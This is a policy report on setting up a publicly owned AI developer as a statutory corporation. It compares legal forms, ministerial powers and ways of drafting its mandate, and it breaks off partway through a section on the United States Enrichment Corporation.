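# Statutory Corporations as Publicly Owned AI Developers: Mandate, Independence and Political Interference

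## What a statutory corporation is and why governments consider owning an AI developer

A statutory corporation is a public body that a legislature creates through its own Act. The Act makes the body a legal person, able to own property, sign contracts and employ staff in its own name, and sets out its purpose, who runs it and how it is funded. The Tennessee Valley Authority in the United States, Ireland's Electricity Supply Board and Britain's former National Coal Board all took this form. Many such bodies must also sell something and cover their costs.

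Supporters of statutory corporations have usually wanted a body that serves the public without taking daily orders from politicians. Some writers and policy researchers now want governments to own an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, which could be set up as a statutory corporation.

### The parts of the corporation

Lawyers call the founding statute the enabling Act. Its central provision is the mandate, which sets out the corporation's purposes and objectives in order of priority. A board of directors runs the corporation. A member of the government, called the responsible minister, answers for it in parliament and has whatever legal powers over it the Act grants.

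In *The Legal Status and Organization of the Public Corporation* (1951), the legal scholar Wolfgang Friedmann set out the common features of these bodies. According to Friedmann, they have no shares or shareholders. The minister appoints the board, and the corporation answers to the government through the minister. Board members and staff are not civil servants. Each corporation has a specific job, unlike a local council, which has many. Friedmann also saw all of them as both instruments of national policy and autonomous bodies with their own legal existence.

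Statutory corporations have different degrees of autonomy depending on their work. Friedmann found that British corporations running an industry had more autonomy than those delivering a social service on a department's behalf. An AI developer could do both kinds of work, selling coding tools to firms while building diagnostic systems for public hospitals.

A state-owned company, by contrast, is an ordinary company under general company law whose shares a government holds. The OECD's *Guidelines on Anti Corruption and Integrity in State Owned Enterprises* (2019) treat both forms as state-owned enterprises, although a statutory corporation qualifies only if its activities are at least partly "of a largely economic nature". Much of the international guidance on state ownership therefore applies to both.

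### Morrison's case, and the gap in it

The classic argument for the statutory corporation comes from Herbert Morrison, a British Labour politician who, as Minister of Transport, drafted a bill to put London's buses, trams and underground railways under one public board. In *Socialisation and Transport* (1933), he called for "public ownership, public accountability, and business management for public ends". He wanted the state to own many more industries without ministers managing them.

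Morrison thought a minister could not really manage a transport system and would have no time for anything else if he tried. He worried more about political pressure. He expected steelmakers to press their members of parliament for cheap freight. Election candidates would promise lower fares to passengers and better conditions to workers, who in some constituencies could decide the result. People looking for jobs or promotion would write to their MPs, and some MPs would help them. Morrison admitted that he had seen politicians influence appointments in local government.

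Under Morrison's scheme, the minister chose the board for its competence, for fixed terms, and could dismiss a member for inability or misbehaviour. Sitting MPs could not serve. The board could pay more than the civil service, since an exceptional manager at £5,000 a year might be better value than an adequate one at £1,000. Disputes over fares went to a tribunal, because Morrison thought prices were too politically embarrassing for a minister to decide. The minister had "no right to interfere with the work of the Board" beyond the duties the statute imposed.

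Morrison accepted that a chairman facing a delicate decision would probably talk to the minister unofficially, to learn the minister's views but not to receive instructions. He denied that this allowed political interference, arguing that no self-respecting board would tolerate it. That safeguard is weak because it depends on the character of people whose reappointment is up to the same minister. His own book also contains evidence against it. Discussing complaints of political bias at the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC), Morrison suspected that the cause was largely interference by government politicians "or the fear of politicians". Such fear can influence a board without any instruction from the minister and without leaving a written record.

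A corporation's legal independence, meaning its protection in law from government control, can therefore differ from its actual independence, meaning how far it decides without government pressure in practice. Political interference, which both are meant to prevent, includes pressure by office-holders outside the powers and procedures of the Act, and also the use of those powers for ends that the Act does not serve. For example, a minister who follows every step of the appointment procedure still interferes if the purpose is to reward a party donor.

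Too much distance from government can also cause problems. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015), which member governments revised in 2024, warns against both politically motivated interference and overly passive ownership. Without supervision, insiders may run the enterprise for their own benefit, and it may not face the threats of takeover and bankruptcy that discipline private managers. Morrison was still adjusting this balance in 1950, after Labour had nationalised coal, rail and electricity. Hansard's *Socialised industries* records the motion he moved in the House of Commons that year, which welcomed further measures of public accountability as long as they were consistent with the boards' duty to manage efficiently.

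### What an AI developer decides

Morrison had buses in mind. An AI developer makes a different set of decisions, and outsiders can see far less of them.

An AI developer begins by training a model, the program that will later answer questions, write code or operate other software. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, a paper in favour of public AI, that this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, data on the scale of the web, and engineers who can keep a supercomputer working. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, put the cost of training the largest models at more than a billion dollars. The developer then adjusts the model with examples and human feedback, so that it follows instructions and refuses some of them. Staff test what it can do, including harmful tasks such as helping to break into computer networks.

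The developer may use the model internally, for its own programming and research, before anyone outside knows it exists. The two main ways to release it are to offer it as an online service, which the developer can withdraw later, and to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which it cannot take back because anyone may have copied them. Spending continues after release because every answer uses computing power.

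An office-holder might want something at each of these steps, such as a data centre in a marginal constituency, a launch before an election, early access for the security services, or gentler answers from the model about the government's record. Hardly anyone outside the developer would notice a change in the training data, whereas passengers notice when a fare goes up. Tan and colleagues write that developers make critical safety decisions while choosing data and training the model, not only when adjusting it later, so a statute that regulated only release would apply after those decisions had been made.

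### What exists so far

Governments already spend a good deal on AI of their own. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a Vanderbilt University study, sorts government efforts to develop chips, computing centres, models and applications into four approaches. Many countries combine several of these approaches.

| Approach | How it works | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
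| Outsourced provision | The government obtains AI resources from private firms through contracts, subsidies or donations | The US research resource pilot; IndiaAI | The state depends on dominant firms and loses expertise |
| Networked collaboration | The government funds universities and non-profit institutes, which largely guide themselves | Canada's AI institutes; Empire AI in New York | Networks struggle to match private scale |
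| State-corporate fusion | The state acts in the market through investment funds and enterprises it owns | China; United Arab Emirates | Outsiders cannot easily tell public benefit from private gain |
| Public options | The government builds and runs AI resources alongside private ones | Japan's ABCI computing system; the Emirati Falcon model | The state must invest heavily for years |

A statutory corporation that trained its own models would be a public option. If it also had to operate commercially, it would take on some of the problems of state-corporate fusion, because the government would own it, be one of its customers and write the rules for its market.

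The best-known publicly funded model is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), by Schneier and Nathan Sanders, reports that it has 70 billion parameters, perhaps a hundredth as many as the largest commercial models. It cost a tiny fraction of what the big laboratories spend, and anyone may use it for free. Schneier and Sanders place its performance a year or two behind the leading models and consider that more than adequate for most applications. That seems fair for routine office work. It is much less reassuring for anyone who wants a public developer in order to control the most dangerous systems, because a developer that far behind does not decide whether those systems are released.

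No country appears to have passed a statute to create an AI developer. Apertus came from existing academic institutions, and the programmes that Sitaraman and Parek describe run mostly through research networks, contracts, government bodies and companies with state investors. Evidence about how such a statute would work therefore has to come from other industries.

### Three proposals

An essay published by Chatham House, the London policy institute, comes closest to the model. It proposes a British AI Corporation, based roughly on the BBC, whose charter would commit it to AI systems that strengthen fairness, honesty and creativity. The corporation would have preferential access to public computing centres as long as it kept to its mission. About £250 million of seed money would let it hire hundreds of experts at market rates for several years. After that, most of its income would come from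 people using its products, much as the early BBC received a share of the price of every radio set sold.

A budget of £250 million would not pay for even one of the most expensive training runs, so the corporation would have to build smaller models or adapt other people's. The plan would let the corporation switch off a function that it found to be unfair, but because it would earn income from use, a popular function would be the hardest to give up. The case for the scheme rests on public trust. The essay cites polling in which 18 per cent of the British public trusted technology companies to build AI responsibly, while 14 per cent trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. People who distrust the government may well distrust a corporation that they think it controls, so the proposal's value depends almost entirely on the corporation actually being independent.

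Schneier wants Canadian universities and public agencies to build and run models as public infrastructure, and would redirect a federal computing programme worth 2 billion Canadian dollars over five years to this purpose. Unlike Morrison, Schneier sees political oversight as an advantage, because public agencies would have to decide openly how to handle copyrighted training data or when to report a dangerous user to the police. Companies now make these decisions in secret. In *Could a national, public ‘CanGPT’ be Canada’s answer to ChatGPT?*, McKelvey instead proposes the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, as a model. According to Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026), the Canadian government currently plans instead to buy stakes in promising private firms and turn them into national champions.

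*Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026), published in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, calls for a model that Australia owns and runs. It responds to the events of 12 June 2026, when, by its account, the US government cited national security and directed Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its model Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic did the same evening. The article's detailed plan is more modest than full ownership, proposing a large equity stake in an Australian developer, with the federal government as the main customer. Its chief example is Mistral, a private French company that supplies the French armed forces on infrastructure under French control.

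### Reasons and doubts

Control of supply is the most concrete reason for public ownership, and the June cut-off shows that the risk is real. That risk does not settle who should own the developer, because France got much of what Australia wants through a contract. Public money alone may not secure national control either. *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) found that more than a third of the companies backed by the British government's flagship AI fund were American-owned.

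Advocates also argue that a public developer could serve small languages, hospitals and schools that profit-seeking firms neglect. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett add that, in fairness, the public should share in the returns because public money paid for decades of the underlying research and the public generated the data. Khanna (2026) sets out their argument in *Who should own AI?* but disagrees with their conclusion.

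One argument for public ownership is that it could make AI safer by easing competitive pressure. A private laboratory that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not wait, and its investors bear the loss. A corporation without shareholders could take more time. Khanna concedes that nationalising the leading laboratories might produce safer AI, though very likely slower and less capable AI as well, and thinks the argument has force only for the most capable models. However, a corporation that relies on sales also loses money when it waits, and a government anxious to keep up with a foreign power may press for speed harder than any investor.

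The usual objections to a publicly owned AI developer are cost and competence. Khanna argues that governments reward caution and accountability, while breakthroughs come from fast trial and error. Tan and colleagues accept that public technology projects have often gone badly, but cite the internet, satellite navigation and the Hubble telescope as successes. These cases show that public money can produce remarkable technology, but they are weaker evidence that a public body could keep pace with private rivals that release better models every few months.

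People across the political spectrum worry about political control of AI developers. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes demands for state control or ownership as a recurring response to new communications technology, always made in the name of safety, security or jobs. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, fears the owners of the private laboratories far more. An enabling Act is meant to address both fears by taking the developer away from private owners without handing it to whoever holds office. Dependence on government funding makes that hard even when nobody means to interfere. Sitaraman and Parek note that Britain's public AI computing programme suffered funding cuts after the 2024 election.

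### An example corporation

This report uses an invented developer, the example corporation, to make drafting choices easier to test. Its enabling Act gives it nine directors on six-year terms, three of which expire every two years, so that a newly elected government does not replace the whole board at once. It spends 2 billion a year in its country's currency. A government grant supplies 60 per cent of this (1.2 billion), contracts with government bodies 25 per cent (500 million), and other sales 15 per cent (300 million).

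The corporation has a large budget compared with the British and Canadian proposals, but a single training run costing a billion would take half of its annual budget. It also depends on the government, as grant-giver or customer, for 85 per cent of its income. Even if its Act barred the minister from giving it orders about any model, its directors would know that funding for the next one depended on the government's goodwill.

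## Choosing the legal form

A government that wants to own all or part of an AI developer can choose from at least five forms. It can set up a unit inside a ministry, create a statutory corporation, register a state-owned company, grant a royal charter or take shares in private developers. The choice matters most when a minister and the developer's leaders disagree, because each form has its own rules on who can change the developer's purposes and who can dismiss its leaders.

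The table shows the usual starting position for each form, under British law for the first four and ordinary company law for the fifth. A special Act or a written agreement can change most of these positions.

| | Ministry unit | Statutory corporation | State-owned company | Royal charter body | Shares in private developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change its purposes, and how fast | Ministers, within days | The legislature, by amending the Act, usually over months | The minister as shareholder, within days or weeks | The government, through a new or amended charter, mostly at renewal | The company's board and shareholders |
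| Who can dismiss its leaders | Senior officials, under civil service rules | Whoever the Act names, on the grounds it lists | The minister as shareholder, in about a month, for any reason | Whoever the charter names | A majority of shareholder votes |
| Can it borrow? | No | If the Act allows, up to any ceiling it sets | Yes in law, usually with finance ministry consent | Within limits agreed with the government | Yes |
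| Can it pay market salaries? | Rarely, because civil service pay rules apply | If the Act leaves pay to the board | More easily, though the finance ministry may control top pay | Usually, within its charter | Yes |
| Can people sue it? | They sue the ministry | Yes, unless the Act grants immunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What must it publish? | Little of its own; the ministry publishes accounts | Whatever the Act requires | Company accounts, plus anything an Act adds | Whatever the charter requires | Company accounts, and more if it is listed |

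The legal forms differ less on borrowing than the table suggests. Government statisticians classify a body by who controls it, so the debts of state-owned companies, like those of statutory corporations, normally count as public debt. A finance ministry therefore has the same reason to restrict borrowing by either. The forms differ much more in control over purposes and dismissals.

### A unit inside a ministry

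Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the UK Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. The OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) describes a remit ranging from computing infrastructure and data to support for frontier models and applications. The unit works mainly as an investor and does not train models itself. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* advertises a £500 million fund, investments of roughly £1 million to £10 million, and up to a million hours of processor time on public supercomputers for each start-up.

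Speed was a large part of the appeal. In her launch speech, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026), Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, complained that a law can take a year to pass and that the Online Safety Act took about eight years. By then, the fund had made two direct investments and signed five agreements giving it first refusal when companies next raised money. Kendall promised that an investment committee would choose companies "free from political interference".

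The arrangements behind that promise are quite careful. Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), but they took no part in recruiting its managing partner, who is a civil servant. The money passes through a government-owned company, British Technology Investments, whose board lets the committee approve deals up to a set limit. In a second answer on Parallel Parliament, the minister added that the board might decide exceptional cases itself.

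However, no statute protects any of this. Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Unit* (2025) records that in September 2025 the same minister told Parliament the unit would invest through the British Business Bank, a different state-owned company. Eight months later the government had chosen another route, without needing a vote. The change may have been sensible, but ministers could weaken the committee just as easily.

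On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the unit's ministry. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office, while science and innovation went to an enlarged business ministry (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Nearly two months later, ministers admitted that they had not yet assigned a few policy areas to a department and that some staff did not know where they would work (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026).

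The fund kept going, and in November the Cabinet Office and the business ministry jointly announced its investment in Fractile, a British chip designer. There is no sign that anyone broke up DSIT to influence the fund's decisions. But if the same thing happened to an AI developer's ministry during a training run, nobody might be sure who could approve the developer's next payment or stop a release. A body with its own Act is less exposed to this risk. For the research funder ARIA, a statutory corporation, the same reorganisation changed only the sponsoring ministry, and ARIA's minister now writes to Parliament from the new one (McDonald, 2026).

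A ministry unit suits work that ministers ought to control closely, such as a classified model for the armed forces. Responsibility is also easy to trace in such a unit. In *DSIT Accounting Officer System Statement 2025*, Munby (2025), as the ministry's most senior official, accepted personal responsibility for accounting for its spending. But close ministerial control is a poor fit for a developer whose models will answer the public's questions about the government.

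### A company with an Act laid over it

Great British Energy, which invests in clean power, is a state-owned company that was given its own statute after it was formed. The government registered it on 10 October 2024, and the *Great British Energy Act 2025* followed on 15 May 2025, according to the company's *Structure and governance*. Ministers did not need Parliament's permission to create the company because, according to the official notes to the Act, the Crown can form companies under common law, as a private person can. The notes also explain that ordinary company law continues to apply except where the Act changes it.

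The *Great British Energy Act 2025* gives the energy secretary three main ways to influence Great British Energy. The first is the power to provide financial assistance. The UK government's factsheet on the Act puts planned investment by the company and its nuclear counterpart at more than £8.3 billion over the parliament.

The second is a statement of strategic priorities. Under clause 5 of the UK Parliament's *Great British Energy Bill*, the minister writes the statement and lays it before Parliament. The company must then publish strategic plans that reflect the statement, act on them, and update them whenever the minister revises or replaces it. The minister issued the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement of Strategic Priorities to Great British Energy* (2025) four months after the Act passed. According to the Welsh Government's summary, its two core objectives are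 to speed up clean energy across the country and to make sure that taxpayers, billpayers, communities and energy workers benefit.

The third means of control is the power to give the company "specific or general directions". A general direction might require it to favour British suppliers, and a specific one might concern a single wind farm.

The Act limits Great British Energy to the energy business but lets the minister change the company's priorities within that field without new legislation. The company describes itself as operationally independent, which may be true from day to day. If an AI developer had the same Act, a minister could replace a priority such as "test thoroughly before release" with "match foreign competitors by next year", and the company would have to rewrite its plans to fit.

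The minister also keeps a shareholder's powers. Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority after 28 days' notice, regardless of the director's contract. A sole shareholder always has that majority. The removed director may be owed compensation.

Many British state-owned companies have no special Act to protect them, and their independence depends on a framework document agreed with the ministry. In the British Business Bank's *Shareholder Framework Document* (2023), the minister undertakes to ensure the bank's operational independence. This undertaking is useful because breaking a published promise is embarrassing, but its legal value is doubtful. HM Treasury's *UK Infrastructure Bank Framework Document* and the *Framework Document* (2025) of NPL, the national measurement laboratory, both state that they convey no legal powers or responsibilities.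 A board would therefore have little basis for a court challenge if a minister disregarded such a document.

### The BBC's expiring charter

A royal charter is a grant by the monarch, on ministers' advice, that creates a legal person. It covers similar matters to an enabling Act. The BBC's charter sets out its mission, public purposes, governance, regulation and funding, and a framework agreement with the government adds detail, according to the UK government's *BBC Charter Review 2025 to 2027*. But ministers draft a charter, and Parliament does not have to pass it clause by clause. A charter also cannot override ordinary law, so a government might still need an Act to give an AI developer special access to health records, for example.

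Britain has traditionally granted the BBC's charter for a fixed period, and the present one expires on 31 December 2027 (Department for Culture, Media and Sport, *Britain's Story*). The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, called it a "bizarre situation" that the BBC would cease to exist if nobody agreed a new charter in time (PoliticsHome, *Public Backs Long-Term Protection For BBC, Poll Suggests*, 2026).

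The expiry date gives the government leverage because, if talks fail, the BBC would lose its legal existence while the minister would face only a political row. Ministers also write the new terms, which members of Parliament can only debate, according to the UK Parliament's record of the review. So the BBC has a reason to accept terms it dislikes, and to avoid angering ministers in the years before renewal, even if they never threaten it. The BBC has also complained, Screen Daily reported, that the uncertainty costs it the discounts available on longer contracts. This would be a serious problem for an AI developer, since data centres and power supplies often require commitments of ten years or more.

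Lisa Nandy, the UK culture secretary, announced in 2026 that the BBC's charter would become permanent. The BBC would no longer risk ceasing to exist when its charter expired, but its terms, structures and funding would still be open to negotiation. Screen Daily reported that Nandy wanted more accountability to licence fee payers in exchange for the permanent charter. The Media Reform Coalition, a campaign group, argues in *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* that governments have used both charter renewal and board appointments to interfere in the BBC. The BBC wants ministers to stop appointing board members.

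Periodic review allows a mandate to be updated as technology changes. A charter written for radio would have served television badly, and AI changes faster than broadcasting. The BBC also accepts that it has no innate right to exist. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026) used the current review of the BBC's charter to press for money to match any new duties. An Act can require a review every five years or so without threatening the corporation's existence, by providing that the existing mandate continues until the legislature changes it.

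### Shares in private developers

A government can also take shares in existing AI developers without changing their legal form. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced one such bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, in June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that companies earning $200 million or more a year from AI would have to pay. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI business, and the government would take equity only in the AI part.

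The shares would go into a fund under seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The fund would pay the public an annual dividend of 5 per cent. According to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, the companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. For the fund to own half of a company with 100 million shares, the company would have to issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

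Sanders wants control as well as revenue. He argued in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Owning half the stock might give them that control, but much would depend on voting rights, because founders of technology companies often hold shares with extra votes. Smaller holdings give almost no control. Fractile's funding round valued it at more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If the Sovereign AI Fund kept to its advertised maximum investment of £10 million, it owns less than 0.2 per cent of the company.

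On 28 August 2026, the Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to members of Congress, published a report on ways for the public to share in AI wealth. It warned that the Sanders bill could face constitutional challenges, as IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) reported. Two grounds seem likely. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and shareholders would argue that demanding half a company is such a taking. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be impractical here. The bill appears to try to avoid that rule by taxing "systemically important AI activity", a phrase highlighted in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*, rather than the ownership of property.

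Critics attack the bill's effects more than its legality. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that it would politicise the industry, deter innovation and give China the lead. Those predictions are hard to test, but one provision supports the one about innovation. A company that later issued more shares, even to pay staff, would have to give the government half of the additional equity. That would make it more expensive to raise money and to recruit engineers who expect stock.

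The American Action Forum's *AI, Brought to You by the Feds* makes a better argument, that a government shareholder may protect incumbents and well-connected firms. A government that paid voters annual dividends from its shares in today's largest developers would lose money whenever a newcomer overtook them, and it would regulate both the newcomer and the developers it partly owned.

Public shareholding is a good way to share profits but a weak way to set a developer's purposes. The companies would still be businesses with other owners to satisfy, and the commission could influence them only through votes and board seats. The bill also leaves the developers open to political interference, since a president who wanted to influence them would start with the seven commissioners.

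### Corporation or company

A government that wants to build its own models can usually, realistically, choose between a statutory corporation and a state-owned company. The case for the company is strong. It can be set up before legislation passes. Great British Energy existed seven months before its Act passed, which is a long time in a field where leading developers release new models every few weeks. Lenders, suppliers and courts already know how a company works. General company law also supplies rules on directors' duties, accounts and insolvency, whereas the drafters of a new corporation must provide for these matters themselves and will probably miss some.

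A government-owned company's greatest advantage may be in hiring. It can offer employees shares, which AI engineers expect and a statutory corporation does not have, although the shares are worth little unless the government might one day sell its stake. It can also bring in a private partner as a minority owner. The form suits technical work well enough. UKNNL, Britain's national nuclear laboratory, is an ordinary government-owned company that has kept its operational autonomy and commercial approach since 2013.

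Some advantages of the company form are smaller than they look. A developer set up as a company must still follow public purchasing rules, which also apply to Great British Energy, as Hill Dickinson's *Update on developments in energy transition in the UK* points out. A statute can also give a corporation freedom over pay and borrowing. The Tennessee Valley Authority's Act, for instance, lets it issue bonds up to a fixed ceiling and sue and be sued in its own name.

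A government could write the same protections into an Act for a company as into an Act for a statutory corporation, but gaps in the Act would have different effects. In a company, the minister, as shareholder, keeps any power the Act does not deal with. A statutory corporation has no shareholder, so a minister who wants to block a release or replace a director must find a provision that allows it. The corporation, too, may do only what its Act permits, so drafters need to give it broad powers to make contracts, hire people and buy equipment.

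Suppose the example corporation's Act allows directors to be dismissed only for misconduct or neglect, and a new government takes office just after three of the nine seats have been filled. The government would wait two years to fill its first three seats and four years to appoint a majority. If the developer were an ordinary company with the same staggered terms in its constitution, the minister could replace all nine directors in about a month.

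A statutory corporation is the better choice when the developer is meant to outlast the government that founds it, and when ministers will be tempted to influence what its models say or when the models are released. It is a poor choice for an investment fund, a short experiment or a project that needs a private co-owner. It also adds little protection where the government can push an amendment through the legislature in a few days, unless the Act contains other safeguards.

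A government that wants to start quickly can register a company to hire the first staff and sign leases, then transfer everything to a statutory corporation once the Act creating it passes. Ministers may get used to a shareholder's powers, however, and lose interest in the bill. Parliament can guard against this by approving only a year or two of funding for the company and refusing to pay for a large training run until the corporation exists.

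## Writing the mandate: how to combine commercial and public objectives

Only the legislature can change a statutory corporation's mandate, so the wording has to work for years and be applied by people who had no part in drafting it. The provisions on money are the hardest to write, because a corporation that relies on sales loses income whenever it delays a model for more testing.

### Four ways to write objectives

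The simplest mandate has a single objective. It could be commercial, such as "operate as a successful business", or public, such as "develop AI for the public benefit", but with a public objective the board has to decide what "public benefit" means.

An unranked list sets out several objectives without an order of importance. For example, an Act might require the corporation to earn a return, protect the public and strengthen national industry. A ranked list puts similar objectives in order, usually by qualifying the lower ones with a phrase such as "so far as consistent with" those above.

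Drafters can also keep a commercial objective but set fixed limits on it, such as legally binding safety duties. The corporation then pursues profit freely within those limits and may not breach them, however profitable that would be.

### Why unranked lists leave the choice to others

Unranked lists of aims are popular because everyone who votes for the Act can find their own aim among them. But almost any decision serves at least one aim on the list, so a board can rarely break such a mandate. In practice, either managers or ministers decide which aim matters most.

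The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how people divide their effort between several tasks in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). A simple version of their model has a manager whose pay is

pay = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here a is a fixed salary, x₁ is measured sales, x₂ is measured safety, and b₁ and b₂ are the bonus rates for sales and safety. If the manager can move hours freely between the two tasks, he will work on both only when an extra hour on either adds the same amount to his pay. Sales are easy to count, but an accident that testing prevented leaves no record. An extra hour on safety therefore hardly changes x₂, so the manager spends it on sales. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the best bonus for sales may be zero, even though sales are easy to measure, if people will do a reasonable amount of both tasks for a fixed salary.

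Directors of a public corporation may receive no bonus, but they care about reappointment and next year's grant. If the responsible minister asks about revenue every quarter and about testing once a year, revenue will matter more to them, even if the Act ranks neither above the other.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *Politicians and Firms* (1994) models bargaining between a politician and a firm's managers. The politician wants the firm to employ more people than it needs, because jobs win votes, while the managers want money. If the politician controls the firm, he can impose the extra jobs, but if the managers control it, he must offer them a subsidy.

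Suppose a minister wants the example corporation to build a data centre in a marginal constituency, at an extra cost of 30 million a year. If "regional development" is on an unranked list of objectives, the minister can present the request as part of the corporation's job, and its accounts won't show the 30 million separately. A board with a clear commercial objective can refuse unless the government pays the extra cost. The minister may still think the votes are worth 30 million a year, so a clear mandate does not always stop the project, but it makes the cost harder to hide as long as the government pays it separately from the corporation's general grant.

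### New Zealand's "successful business"

New Zealand wrote this idea into law. The Treasury estimated that in 1984 government trading bodies accounted for a fifth of the country's capital investment and returned minus 3 per cent, NZ Herald later reported. The Labour government partly blamed their mix of commercial and social objectives, according to Te Ara, the official online encyclopedia.

Section 4 of New Zealand's *State-Owned Enterprises Act 1986* gives every state enterprise the principal objective of operating "as a successful business". To this end, each must be as profitable and efficient as comparable businesses outside government, be a good employer, and show a sense of social responsibility. Te Ara's *State-owned Enterprises Act* explains that these enterprises are state-owned companies, but a statutory corporation's Act could use the same words.

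The section is less focused on a single objective than its reputation suggests, because it contains a short list of objectives without ranking them. In practice, profit carries the most weight. The duty of social responsibility requires a board to have regard to the community's interests and try to accommodate them "when able to do so", and a board under competitive pressure can nearly always claim that it was unable to.

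Under section 7, if the government wants an enterprise to provide goods or services, it must make an agreement with the enterprise and pay all or part of the price. A minister who wanted the postal company to keep an unprofitable rural branch open, for instance, would have to pay the company to do so. Each board must also list, in a yearly statement of its plans, any activities for which it seeks compensation, even if the government has not agreed to pay. Ministers can order a board to change most of that statement, including its objectives, but not the list of compensation claims.

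An AI developer would need a broader rule than section 7, which covers only goods and services. Cheap access for hospitals would qualify, but withholding a dangerous model would not, because it provides no service to anyone. The words "whole or part" would also let a minister pay 1 million for a service that costs 20 million.

The politician Lockwood Smith defended New Zealand's separation of objectives by arguing that multiple objectives complicate accountability and that taxpayers carry the resulting risk. New South Wales made a similar division in its *State Owned Corporations Act 1989*, which has separate sections for principal objectives and non-commercial activities. In *How are the Government's Commercial Businesses Faring?*, Barry (2022) described impressive early gains in performance in New Zealand, but added that the Treasury's latest figures suggested they were not lasting. Those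 gains are evidence that a clear commercial objective can improve commercial results, but they provide little evidence about harms that never appear in a company's accounts, which are the main worry with AI.

New Zealand's *Crown Entities Act 2004* reversed the priorities for another group of public bodies. It requires their boards to carry out their functions effectively and in a spirit of public service, manage their assets prudently and try to stay financially viable. These bodies exist to serve the public within financial limits, which is closer to what most advocates of public AI have in mind.

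### A three-month delay

Suppose the example corporation has finished a model, and its testers ask for three more months. Waiting would cost the corporation 50 million in income. It would also cut the chance of an accident or misuse that does 5 billion of harm to the public, from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

- Expected harm if the corporation releases now: 2% × 5 billion = 100 million
- Expected harm if it waits: 0.5% × 5 billion = 25 million
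- Expected harm avoided by waiting: 75 million
- Net gain to the public: 75 million − 50 million = 25 million

The last line includes the corporation's lost income as a cost to the public, because the public owns the corporation. On these figures, the corporation should wait.

However, the corporation would not bear all of the harm itself. If it bore a tenth through compensation claims and lost customers, waiting would save it only 7.5 million and cost it 50 million. A board that looked only at the accounts would release the model. Waiting would pay for itself only if the corporation bore at least two-thirds of the harm. The 50 million is also a sixth of the corporation's yearly sales outside government.

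| Drafting style | Sample wording | Result in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single commercial objective | "Operate as a successful business" | Release now | Ignores nine-tenths of the harm |
| Unranked list | "Earn a return, protect the public and strengthen national industry" | Either choice complies | Managers or ministers decide |
| Ranked list | "Protect the public from serious harm and, so far as consistent with that, earn a return" | Wait | Can demand endless testing |
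| Commercial objective under fixed constraints | "Earn a return, but release no model with more than a 1% chance of causing harm above 1 billion" | Wait | Gives no reason to go below 1% |

A strictly ranked list can make a board too cautious. Suppose that, after the three months, another year of testing would cost 200 million and cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. That would avoid only 5 million of expected harm, but a board that had to put safety first in every case would have to pay for the testing. The word "serious" helps a little, and requiring "reasonable" precautions helps more, although that requirement restores some of the discretion that the ranking removed.

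Fixed constraints work better when the numbers are uncertain, as they would be here. If the testers had put the starting risk at 1.4 per cent instead of 2, waiting would cost 50 million and avoid only 45 million of harm, so the calculation would favour release. Nobody can estimate the risk of a new model that precisely, so a manager in a hurry could argue for the lower figure without lying. A limit of 1 per cent would block the release on either estimate. The limit's effect would still depend on who makes the estimate, because a determined manager could press the testers to report 0.9 per cent.

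The government could also extend the New Zealand approach and pay the corporation to delay the release. A payment of 42.5 million would cover its loss. But a corporation that learned it could earn money this way would have a reason to announce risky releases and wait for an offer.

### The United States Enrichment Corporation

In 1999, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a former US government corporation, asked for such a payment. Congress had created USEC in 1992 to take over two plants, in Kentucky and Ohio, that had once enriched uranium for bombs and now enriched it for power stations. Its chief executive, William Timbers, later described its original instructions to a congressional hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Commerce's *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000). He listed five tasks without mentioning any order of priority: restructure the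 plants, run them like a business, make a profit, carry out a deal to buy Russian uranium, and prepare USEC for sale.

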